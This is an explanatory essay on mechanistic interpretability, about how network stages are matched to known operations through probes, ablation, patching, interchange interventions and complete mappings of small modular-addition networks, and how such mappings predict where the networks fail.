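# Mapping a deep network's stages onto known operations to find its strengths and weaknesses

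## What does it mean to map a network onto known operations, and why would it reveal failures?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its answers. One approach is to match parts of the network to operations people already understand, such as a filter, a carry in addition, a table lookup or a rotation. If a part matches an operation, what is known about the operation also applies to that part, including which inputs cause the operation to fail.

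Mapping is needed because nobody writes the steps of a neural network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers know the exact arithmetic of a trained network, but not why it results in the behaviour they see, according to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023). This gap makes it "hard to diagnose failure modes", to repair them and to certify a model as safe.

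### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number (a weight), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A very common choice is max(0, x), which replaces negative sums with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the output of earlier layers as its input. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by running the network on many examples and adjusting each weight slightly to bring the output closer to the desired one. A stage is any part of a network whose output feeds later parts, whether a single layer, a group of layers or something smaller.

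Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, use filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three by three, that the network slides across the picture, computing a weighted sum at each position. If the left column of the grid holds −1, the middle column 0 and the right column +1, the sum is zero on an evenly lit patch and large where a dark area on the left meets a bright one on the right. This filter is a standard vertical-edge detector with well-known limits. Brightening the whole picture by a fixed amount leaves its output unchanged, a horizontal edge gives zero, and speckle noise produces false edges.

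Most language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token's position the network keeps a list of numbers that successive layers update. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights that add up to one, called its attention pattern, and uses them to bring in a weighted average of the information at other positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are ordinary layers of neurons that work on each position separately. At the end, the network produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied about the smallest model that has both attention heads and an MLP layer, with one block of heads and one layer of 512 neurons. The paper describes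 it as in some sense the simplest language model that researchers "profoundly don't understand".

### What counts as a mapping

A mapping is a claim that given stages of a network carry out given known operations. It has to name the stages and the operations, and it has to spell out how the activations correspond to the operations' variables. Suppose a stage receives activations x and produces h(x), and the proposed operation is f. The mapping then supplies one translation, s, from the incoming activations to the inputs of f, and another, t, from the outgoing activations to its result. It holds over a stated range of inputs if, for every x in that range,

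t(h(x)) = f(s(x)).

A stage of a network maps onto a known operation if running the stage and translating its output gives the same value as translating its input and applying the operation. In a network that adds numbers, one activation might be near 0 when there is no digit to carry and near 5 when there is one, so the translation would be "divide by 5 and round". Researchers can test such a mapping by replacing the activation with its value from another input (an interchange intervention) and checking whether the answer changes as the rules of carrying require. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the long-term ambition as a specification of the whole network that is potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

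Mapping a network onto known operations differs from drawing a heat map, which colours the pixels or words that contributed most to one answer. Sharkey and colleagues associate heat maps with the question "why did the model make this decision?" and mappings with "how does the model solve this class of problems?" A heat map may show that an answer depended on the right two numbers without showing what the network did with them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes up an earlier complaint by Leavitt and Morcos that such pictures often work as descriptive aids and make no claim that an experiment could refute. Attention patterns are also easy to over-interpret. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that, for a task built on properly nested brackets, a variety of attention patterns allow near-optimal performance,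 many of them perhaps uninterpretable.

Labeling a neuron also falls short. Researchers usually choose a label by looking for what the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly have in common. Sometimes they have nothing obvious in common. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, possibly because networks store more features than they have neurons (the superposition hypothesis). Even when the inputs clearly share something, the label can mislead. Lee and colleagues imagine an English-to-Spanish translation model in whose training texts all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article *el* could be labeled "doctor" or "male", and both labels would fit every training sentence. But if the neuron responds to doctors, the model assigns gender by profession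 and would use *el* for a woman who is a doctor, a bias it would not show if the neuron responds to males.

Labels for neurons become more useful when we trace the weights that connect the neurons. *Interpretability*, a call for research proposals that Chris Olah wrote and Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published, gives an example from the image classifier InceptionV1, where one neuron detects wheels and another, one layer later, detects cars. The weights between them must be positive at the bottom of the car detector's window and nowhere else, because cars have wheels at the bottom. This connection is a template, an operation whose behaviour is well known, so anyone who recognises it can guess that it won't help the network detect a car lying on its roof.

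### From the operation to the failure

The guess about the overturned car follows a pattern of reasoning that applies much more widely:

1. A stage carries out operation f.
2. Operation f gives correct results under certain conditions, and outside them it gives wrong results of a known kind.
3. The network's answer depends on the result of that stage.
4. So the network should be reliable inside those conditions, as far as this stage is concerned, and outside them it should fail in the known way.

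The conclusion applies to strengths as well as weaknesses. If f is correct for every input in some range, the stage is correct there too, including on untested inputs. Olah compared this to ordinary software, where testing catches the problems somebody anticipated and programmers guard against others by reading the code and reasoning about it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the engineering tolerances of a well-understood instrument, which specify the edge cases where the instrument may fail.

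Taking the larger of two numbers is about the simplest task on which to try the argument. A program can compare a and b and pick the larger. It can compute (a + b + |a − b|)/2. Or it can compute b + max(0, a − b), which suits a neural network best, since one neuron delivers max(0, a − b) and a later layer only has to add b. In exact arithmetic the three methods always agree. Now suppose that the machine rounds every result to three significant digits:

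| a | b | Compare and pick | (a + b + \|a − b\|)/2 | b + max(0, a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | −1000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1000 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 997 | 990 | 997 | 1000 | 997 |

With a = 1 and b = −1000, the difference a − b is 1001, which rounds to 1000 in three digits. The second method then computes (−999 + 1000)/2 = 0.5, and the third computes −1000 + 1000 = 0. If the inputs are swapped, the third method gives the right answer, because a − b is negative, max(0, a − b) is zero, and the method returns b exactly. The last row shows another fault, which only the second method has, because the sum 1987 does not fit into three digits.

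Ordinary tests would not distinguish the three programs. They agree on all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, since no sum or difference of two such numbers needs more than three digits. A heat map based on sensitivity would not help either. For a = 7 and b = 3, a small change in a moves the output by the same amount in all three programs, and a small change in b does nothing, so each map highlights only a. But a person who knows that the program uses the third method can list its mistakes without running it. With b = −1000, it will return 0 when a is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and 10 when a is 6, 7, 8 or 9. Three-digit precision is realistic, since bfloat16, a number format widely used for large networks, keeps between two and three digits.

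Networks that all do well on ordinary tests can still follow different rules. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of up to 40 brackets, using data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule checks whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones; the other checks that they nest properly, so that at no point have more brackets closed than opened. All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary test strings. The researchers then tried strings such as ")(", where the counts match but the nesting fails. Some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A small group went by the first symbol alone, which they cannot have done on the ordinary strings, given their accuracy there.

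Attention patterns on ordinary strings helped predict which rule a network would apply to the new strings. Networks were more likely to apply the nesting rule if they had at least one attention head whose pattern separated positions where closing brackets were ahead from positions where they were not. (Lee and colleagues rate attention patterns as not falsifiable, reproducible or predictive, but this result is at least an exception on prediction.) These patterns fall short of a mapping, though, because they don't show whether a head helps to carry out the rule. When the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of bracket-tracking head became worse at applying the nesting rule to the new strings, while networks with another type became better. Heads of the second type therefore accompanied the nesting rule but did not help to carry it out.

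The same experiments cast doubt on steps 1 and 3 of the argument. A quarter of the heads of that second type switched to tracking the opposite set of positions on the new strings, so a description that was accurate on familiar inputs became inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, where failures are most likely. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but it had large effects on the new ones. A researcher who tested only ordinary strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. A mapping therefore needs a stated range, and somebody has to check it near the edge of that range.

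### Explaining, predicting, repairing, bounding

How much of a network a mapping must cover, and how firmly it must be established, depends on what people want to use it for. Explaining a known error requires the least, because the mapping only has to hold on the input that went wrong and on similar inputs. For example, if a program returns 0 for 1 and −1000, the third method explains the error because it loses the last digit of 1001. An explanation found after the fact can be just a plausible story, and the best protection is to require it to produce the exact wrong answer. The second method also loses that digit, but it would have returned 0.5 rather than 0.

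A mapping can predict an error that nobody has seen only if it holds on untried inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. There are signs that such prediction can work in language models. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answer would be correct in tasks that included symbol manipulation and knowledge retrieval. One method checked whether the key internal variables were present as the proposed mechanism requires, and the other based its prediction on those variables' values. On unfamiliar inputs, both did better than methods that ignored causal role. Together with the bracket experiments, this suggests that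 internal signals are more dependable when they have a causal role, though that role is not strictly necessary. Predicting that an answer will be wrong is still much less informative than predicting which wrong answer the model will give.

Repair requires a stage that engineers can change without disturbing the rest. This is easy in the toy example, where keeping a fourth digit in the difference preserves 1001 and gives the answer 1. It is harder in large networks. Lee and colleagues list three common problems: changing one internal feature affects several behaviours, the same change works on one input but not on a similar one, and several features all seem to control the same behaviour. One of the successes they cite is a network for assessing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, whose results improved significantly after specialists' corrections. Its designers had trained it from the start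 to compute concepts that experts had specified, so nobody had to discover the mapping.

Bounding performance is the most demanding use because it requires a limit that holds for every input in a given range. For the third method, a short calculation gives this limit. Rounding to three significant digits shifts a number by at most 0.5 per cent, so rounding the difference shifts the answer by at most 0.5 per cent of the gap between a and b, and rounding the final sum adds at most 0.5 per cent of that sum. For a network, the same kind of guarantee needs an account of every stage that can affect the output, since a single unexplained path could carry an error of any size. According to Olah's text, as published by Bergal and Beckstead, this would require a theory of what every neuron does and a proof by induction, in which the researcher takes the theories for one layer as given and shows that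 the weights produce what the theory predicts for the next. He wrote that the same process could then verify certain types of safety claim.

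## How is a stage matched to an operation, and how is the match tested?

Suppose a network takes three digits, a, b and c, and outputs their sum, and a researcher suspects that it first computes a + b and then adds c. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses such a network to explain a general procedure. The researcher writes down the suspected algorithm with its intermediate values (here a + b) and looks for places in the network that might hold them. The researcher then changes the activations there and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the algorithm.

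Many researchers work in the opposite order, first looking for the components that matter for some behaviour and then trying to work out what those components compute. Knowing that a layer matters for addition isn't enough to predict which sums the network will get wrong, and a guess that the network carries digits is hard to test until someone proposes where in the network the carry might be.

### Reading a value with a probe

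A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a network's activations. For the adding network, researchers would record one stage's activations on many inputs, pair each record with the correct value of a + b, and train the probe to predict that value. If the probe also succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

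One well-known study applied probes to BERT, a transformer that Google trained largely to fill in missing words. Older language software often worked as a pipeline. One program labelled words as nouns or verbs, another worked out the grammar of the sentence, and later ones determined who did what to whom (semantic roles) and which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes for eight tasks of this kind while keeping BERT's weights fixed. Each probe received only the activations at the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

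"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" used probes in two ways to find which layers handle which language tasks. It let each probe learn how much weight to give each layer. It also trained a series of probes with access to more and more layers, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score. In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures gave roughly the order of the traditional language-processing pipeline, with parts of speech earliest, then grammatical structure, semantic roles and coreference.

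The order of the stages holds on average, but some examples in the same paper depart from it. In one, a baseball player "smoked toronto in the playoffs", and probes on early layers labelled Toronto as a place. In later layers, once the probes identified Toronto as the thing that somebody smoked, the label changed to an organisation, the team. A strict pipeline could not have gone back to correct the label, so a mapping onto one would predict a familiar weakness, that a mistake in an early stage spoils everything after it.

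Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined these probes and concluded that the separation into layers lacks conclusive empirical support. They don't deny that BERT's structure has a linguistic basis. They used a new probe, GridLoc, which also takes account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and detected stronger regularities than those tied to layers. They doubt that layer depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

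This dispute is about where BERT keeps its information. Whether BERT uses the information there is a separate matter, which a probe cannot settle even if its location is right. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged this themselves, writing that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used". Geiger and colleagues constructed a network in which anyone can check the problem by hand. It has three neurons:

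n₁ = a + b, n₂ = a + b + c, n₃ = c.

The output is n₂, and the other two neurons have a weight of zero, so overwriting n₁ and n₃ with any numbers would leave the answer correct. Yet a probe on n₁ would predict a + b perfectly, and a probe on n₃ would predict c perfectly. A researcher who relied on these probes would wrongly conclude that the network computes a partial sum and then adds the last digit, and that a fault in n₁ would cause wrong answers.

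Probes can also miss information that is present in a form the classifier can't extract.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers have to interfere with a component to find out whether a network uses it. Ablation replaces the component's output with a neutral or unrelated value, such as zero or the output's average over many inputs. If the network's answers get worse on some inputs, it depended on the component for those inputs. Forcing attention heads to spread their attention evenly, as in the bracket experiments, is a form of ablation.

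Ablation is much less informative about what the component computes. For example, in an adding network that does use a partial sum, a researcher might fix that sum at 9, the average for two random digits. The network then gives the right answer only when the true partial sum is 9, which is the case for 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Accuracy falls from 100 to 10 per cent whether the stage holds a + b or b + c.

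Another problem with setting the activation to zero is that zero need not mean "no information". If the network stores the partial sum minus 9, an activation of zero means that the sum is 9, and later stages will use 9 as the sum. In other networks, the stage may never produce zero, so the resulting errors may be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

An ablation that has no effect also doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant. Suppose two neurons hold the same positive number and a later stage takes the larger of them. Removing either neuron changes nothing, but removing both would ruin the answer. Similarly, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the effects of removing connections one at a time may poorly predict the effect of removing several together.

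Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it has on another input. (Some researchers also use the term for setting an activation to zero or adding noise to it.) The advantage of using a value from another input is that the component really produces that value, though its combination with the rest of the network's activations may still be unusual. Researchers often use patching to rank components by how far the output moves. This ranking shows where to look, but many different operations could give a component the same score. To test whether a component performs a particular operation, the researcher has to predict what the output will become.

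### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention is activation patching with such a prediction attached. It needs two inputs, a base and a source. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), the test of the adding network goes as follows:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 7) and save the activation of the stage that might hold the partial sum.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but put the saved activation in place of the stage's own.
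3. Make the same exchange in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

If the network first computes a + b, the saved activation stands for 4 + 5 = 9. The network then adds the 3 from the base input, and the answer is 12. If it first computes b + c, the activation stands for 5 + 7 = 12, the network adds the 1 from the base input, and the answer is 13. A single exchange is enough to distinguish the two algorithms, even though they give the same answer on every ordinary sum.

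An answer of 13 would leave a third possibility open, since a network that first adds a and c would also produce it (4 + 7 + 2). After the exchange, the answer equals the base total plus the differences between source and base in the two digits that the stage covers. For (4, 5, 7) these differences are 3, 3 and 4, and because two of them are equal, two of the algorithms give the same answer. The choice of source therefore matters:

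| What the stage holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| the whole sum | 15 | 16 | 13 |
| a value the network never uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues illustrate their method with the input (4, 5, 6), which cannot separate the three orders of addition. This doesn't weaken the method, because it requires the algorithm and the network to agree on all pairs of inputs. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs. If the two agree after every possible exchange, for each of the algorithm's intermediate values, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that the algorithm's variables play the same causal roles as the parts of the network that represent them.

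Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report the share they pass, the interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory, uses it to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network. Let A(p; V from q) be the algorithm's answer to base p after its variable V has taken the value it has on source q. Let N(p; L from q) be the network's answer to p after the same exchange at place L. For a set D of pairs,

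accuracy = (number of pairs in D for which N(p; L from q) = A(p; V from q)) / (number of pairs in D).

The result depends on which pairs are in D. If base and source have the same partial sum, the exchange should change nothing, so even a place that the network never uses passes the test. The partial sums match in about 7 per cent of pairs of random digits. For a variable with only two values, such as a carry, the values match in about half of pairs, so an accuracy of 50 per cent may not be evidence of a match between stage and operation.

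Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on BERT, using the task of deciding how two sentences relate, for example whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A known algorithm solves this task by working out how matching words relate, then matching phrases, then the whole sentences. After further training for the task, BERT answered 88.5 per cent of the test examples correctly, against 46.3 per cent for an LSTM, an older type of network. The researchers looked for the relation between matching phrases inside both networks, running a million exchanges on 1,000 examples for each place they considered. They then measured the largest set of examples within which every exchange gave the predicted answer. The sets were sizeable in BERT for almost all the phrases, and much smaller in the LSTM.

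They also tested the same places with probes. For the noun phrase at the end of the sentence, probes could predict the relation at nearly every place tested, whereas exchanges succeeded at only a few, with the best result in the fourth layer. The pattern stayed the same after correcting for the probe's own ability to learn by subtracting its accuracy on a task with random labels. The problem in the three-neuron example therefore also occurs in a real network, since most of the places in BERT from which a probe could read the relation failed the causal test.

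The exchanges in these experiments used only examples that the network had answered correctly, which seriously limits their use for finding weaknesses. Mueller and colleagues apply the same filter in their tests of intermediate variables. The filter makes sense when the aim is to find out how a network succeeds, but high accuracy on such examples is no evidence that the mapping still holds when the network fails.

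The same test can also be used as a training target. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to train a network to implement a chosen algorithm internally.

### When no single neuron holds the value

So far the partial sum has had a place to itself, but networks can spread a value over several neurons. Suppose S is the partial sum a + b, and a stage has two neurons:

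n₁ = S + 2c, n₂ = 2S − c.

The network computes its answer as (3n₁ + n₂)/5, which equals S + c. On the base (1, 2, 3) the neurons hold 9 and 3, and on the source (4, 5, 7) they hold 23 and 11. Exchanging only the first neuron gives 14.4, exchanging only the second gives 7.6, and exchanging both gives 16, the source's total. None of these is the 12 that the algorithm predicts, although the network does compute a + b first.

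The partial sum lies along a direction in the space of the two neurons. The combination n₁ + 2n₂ always equals 5S, and 2n₁ − n₂ always equals 5c. If the researcher takes the first combination from the source and keeps the second from the base, S becomes 9 while c remains 3. Both neurons then hold 15, and the answer is 12.

Here the direction follows from the formulas, but in a trained network nobody knows it beforehand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for learning it. The search starts with random directions at right angles to one another. It exchanges the activations along some of them, compares the network's answer with the algorithm's, and adjusts the directions to reduce the mismatch, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends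 the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model. The extended search also learns how many directions each variable needs, which avoids a separate search for each possible number of directions.

The search trains the directions to pass the test, so a fair score has to come from pairs not used in training. Even then, the freedom of the search is a concern because a sufficiently flexible alignment can provably fit almost any algorithm to a network.

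### Matching every step

Interchange interventions change the inside of a network, but they judge the result by its final answer. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that this never directly compares the intermediate values in the network with those in the algorithm. They propose four axioms that a valid mapping should satisfy:

| | One stage at a time | All stages up to a given point |
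|---|---|---|
| The intermediate values match | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| The network's answer stays the same when the operation replaces the stage | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Component equivalence requires the condition from the definition of a mapping, t(h(x)) = f(s(x)), to hold on all but a small share of inputs, ε. A researcher can estimate ε just by counting the mismatches on a set of test inputs. Replaceability also requires a translation from the operation's result back into activations, so that the rest of the network can continue from there.

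Whole sequences of stages have separate conditions because errors can accumulate. If each of ten operations is wrong for a different 5 per cent of inputs, the complete chain could be wrong for half of them.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer they had trained on a logic problem. The network is given a formula made of ten clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁", with at most five variables, and has to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes all the clauses true. It got 99.76 per cent of test formulas right. According to the mapping, the first block of layers collects the two parts of each clause. The second block then tests the 32 possible assignments, using 34 neurons that respond to formulas satisfied by particular assignments. If any one of these neurons is strongly active, the network answers "satisfiable".

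The researchers compared two descriptions of the neurons. The simple one gives each neuron a list of assignments and says that it responds if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can also express that some assignments make a neuron less active. The figures are upper confidence bounds on the error:

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of active neurons differs | 30.9% | 18.2% |
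| Final answer differs | 0.29% | 1.28% |

Comparing only final answers would favor the simple lists, although they are clearly worse at describing what the neurons do. The first row uses a strict standard, counting a mismatch if even one of the 34 neurons differs. Many of these differences do not change the output, because one active neuron is enough for "satisfiable".

The error in the final answers is small, but so is the network's own error rate, at 0.24 per cent. A program that solved every formula correctly would disagree with the network on only about 0.24 per cent of formulas. It would match the network's final answers more closely than either description in the second row, while reproducing none of the network's mistakes. Overall agreement is therefore too weak a test for a mapping that is supposed to explain failures, so some researchers also measure error agreement, the share of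 the network's wrong answers that the mapping reproduces.

Testing replaceability also suggested that the network relies on how active a neuron is, which the descriptions leave out. They treat a neuron as either on or off, so to write the result back into the network the researchers had to choose an activation for "on". They set it well above the threshold they had used to read the neurons. Without this boost, the replacement changed 13.5 per cent of the network's answers with the simple lists and 24.9 per cent with the decision trees.

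Researchers partly decide what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues checked an existing mapping of a network that adds numbers modulo 113, where results wrap around like the hours on a clock. At the second stage, they treated internal values as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed, and they found no mismatches. When they instead compared values rounded to one decimal place, the mapping failed completely at that stage. The more lenient first standard is reasonable if only the answer matters, but it removes some of the scrutiny that the axioms were meant to add.

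### How well the methods work on language models

Researchers used to test new methods on tasks and measures of their own choosing, which made the results hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues gives researchers common tasks, models and scores. Its four language models have between 117 million and 8 billion parameters, all small by current standards. One part tests how well methods find the components and connections behind a behaviour, and another how well they find a given intermediate variable.

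In the first part, a method proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them. The benchmark ablates everything outside each circuit, using activations from a contrasting input, and measures the gap between the logits of the two inputs' correct answers. If m is this gap, then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full network) − m(empty circuit)).

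A value of 1 means the circuit alone produces the same gap as the full network. The benchmark averages the distance from 1 across all circuit sizes, so lower scores are better.

Random circuits score around 0.7. The best method overall uses gradients to estimate what patching each connection would do, without running every patch. It scores between 0.00 and 0.04 on arithmetic and on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". On the harder set of school science questions, it scores 0.22. Patching every connection exactly can do much worse than the estimate. In Qwen-2.5, for example, exact patching scored 0.49 on the sentences with names, against 0.02 for the estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because exact patching is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and because it tests each connection in isolation.

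A method can get a low score without finding a circuit small enough for a person to understand, because the score is an even average over all circuit sizes, and circuits with fewer than 5 per cent of the connections account for only a twentieth of it. A method whose circuits failed entirely below that size and were perfect above it would still score about 0.05. The benchmark also includes a small network that its creators trained to contain a known circuit. The best method scored 0.81 at separating that circuit's connections from the others, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

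The part on intermediate variables uses interchange interventions, which replace a variable's value on a base input with its value on a source input. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the source question has its answer in a different position and uses different letters. Replacing the position should make the model choose the letter that the base question has at the source's position, while replacing the letter should make it give the source's letter. For addition, the variable is the carry. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, the replacement removes the carry, so the answer should change from 42 to 32.

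These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1, the largest of the four models, at the best layer for each method:

| Method | Answer position, questions about colours | Answer position, easier science questions | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 91% | 84% | 65% |
| Selected neurons | 73% | 82% | 58% |
| Selected principal components | 74% | 83% | 56% |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 65% | 67% | 55% |
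| All activations at one place | 68% | 72% | 45% |

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its features did no better than plain neurons. Distributed alignment search did best overall, as expected, since it is the only method that uses the proposed algorithm to find its directions. It also had some success at separating a city's country, continent and language, with accuracies of 64 to 85 per cent in the two models tested. All these figures are the benchmark's own baselines from 2025, and its public leaderboards accept newer methods.

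The results for the carry are weaker than they look, because a place with no effect on the output would still score roughly 25 per cent. It would pass about half of the pairs with a random source, which made up half of the test, and none of the others, where the exchange always had to change the answer. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1 and regard the results for Gemma-2, where the best accuracy was 44 per cent, as no better than chance. The models may add without using a carry, or they may store it in a form that no straight direction captures. The benchmark's baselines also searched only two positions in the text, so their failure is some evidence against a carry that lies along a direction at those positions, but it doesn't show that the models never carry.

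## What does a complete mapping of a small network show about where it fails?

The methods in the benchmark found hardly any trace of a carry in language models, which learn arithmetic along with everything else. Small networks trained only for arithmetic are easier to analyze, and researchers have described nearly the whole computation for a few of them. If such a mapping makes a wrong prediction about a failure, little unexplained computation remains that could account for the error.

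### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

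The trained network adds by rotation:

1. Its first weights turn each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine the points for a and b into the point for their sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

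   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights compare this point with the point for every possible answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, which is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the maximum. The network computes this score for several frequencies at once and adds the results.

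A clock face shows the same calculation with only 12 numbers, 30 degrees apart. Take 4 + 9. The point for 4 is at 120 degrees, with cosine −0.5 and sine 0.87. The point for 9 is at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The identities in step 2 give

cosine = (−0.5)(0) − (0.87)(−1) = 0.87

sine = (0.87)(0) + (−0.5)(−1) = 0.5

which is the point at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. In step 3, the answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

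With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998, so a tiny error could change the answer. The network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and only the right answer scores high on all of them. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5. An answer that is off by one scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 = −1.97, and the strongest rival, which is off by 16, scores 2.59.

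The mapping explains why the network succeeds on pairs left out of training. The rotation works for any two numbers once the network has placed them on the circles, whereas a memorised table would have no entry for a missing pair. Each number appears in nearly 70 of the training pairs, so the network had many examples from which to learn where to place it.

Nanda and colleagues tested the mapping by removing parts of the computation. When they kept only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that the mapping requires, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, the network's loss (the measure of error used in training) fell by half. When they removed those ten directions and kept everything else, the loss was worse than for random guessing. So the part of the network outside the mapping makes its predictions slightly worse. These results are strong evidence for the mapping, but they also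 mean that any small errors that remain come at least partly from the part nobody has described.

The mapping also leaves unexplained how the MLP layer carries out step 2. The identities in that step multiply sines by cosines, but the layer's neurons can only take weighted sums and replace negative results with zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how such neurons produce the required values, and argues that the layer performs numerical integration, which approximates an integral by a finite sum.

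The circles appear in more than one network. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls them a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes that researchers have also found numbers arranged on several circles in larger, general-purpose models.

### The same circles, another procedure

A network with such circles does not necessarily add by rotation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and in the other every attention head always spread its attention evenly. Both networks learned circles, but the standard one added by rotation, which they call the Clock, while the other used a different procedure, which they call the Pizza.

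The Clock has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b. Standard attention can do this, because it multiplies information from the input by weights that also depend on the input. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two points together before they reach the neurons. The Pizza therefore starts from the midpoint between them, which is at

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

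The second factor gives a direction that depends only on the sum. The first factor sets the distance from the centre, and if it is negative it also flips the point to the other side. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The neurons work out which line the midpoint is closest to, for which they need only an absolute value. The resulting scores for an answer c are:

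Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the Pizza's weakness. It is close to 1 if a and b are near each other on the circle and close to 0 if they are on opposite sides. On the clock face with 12 numbers, the scores are:

| Sum | Right answer | Clock score | Pizza score | Pizza's lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
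| 4 + 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 4 + 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers 4 and 10 are opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is its centre. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is also the centre, but 4 + 10 gives 2 while 3 + 9 gives 0. A later stage that received only the midpoint could not tell these sums apart.

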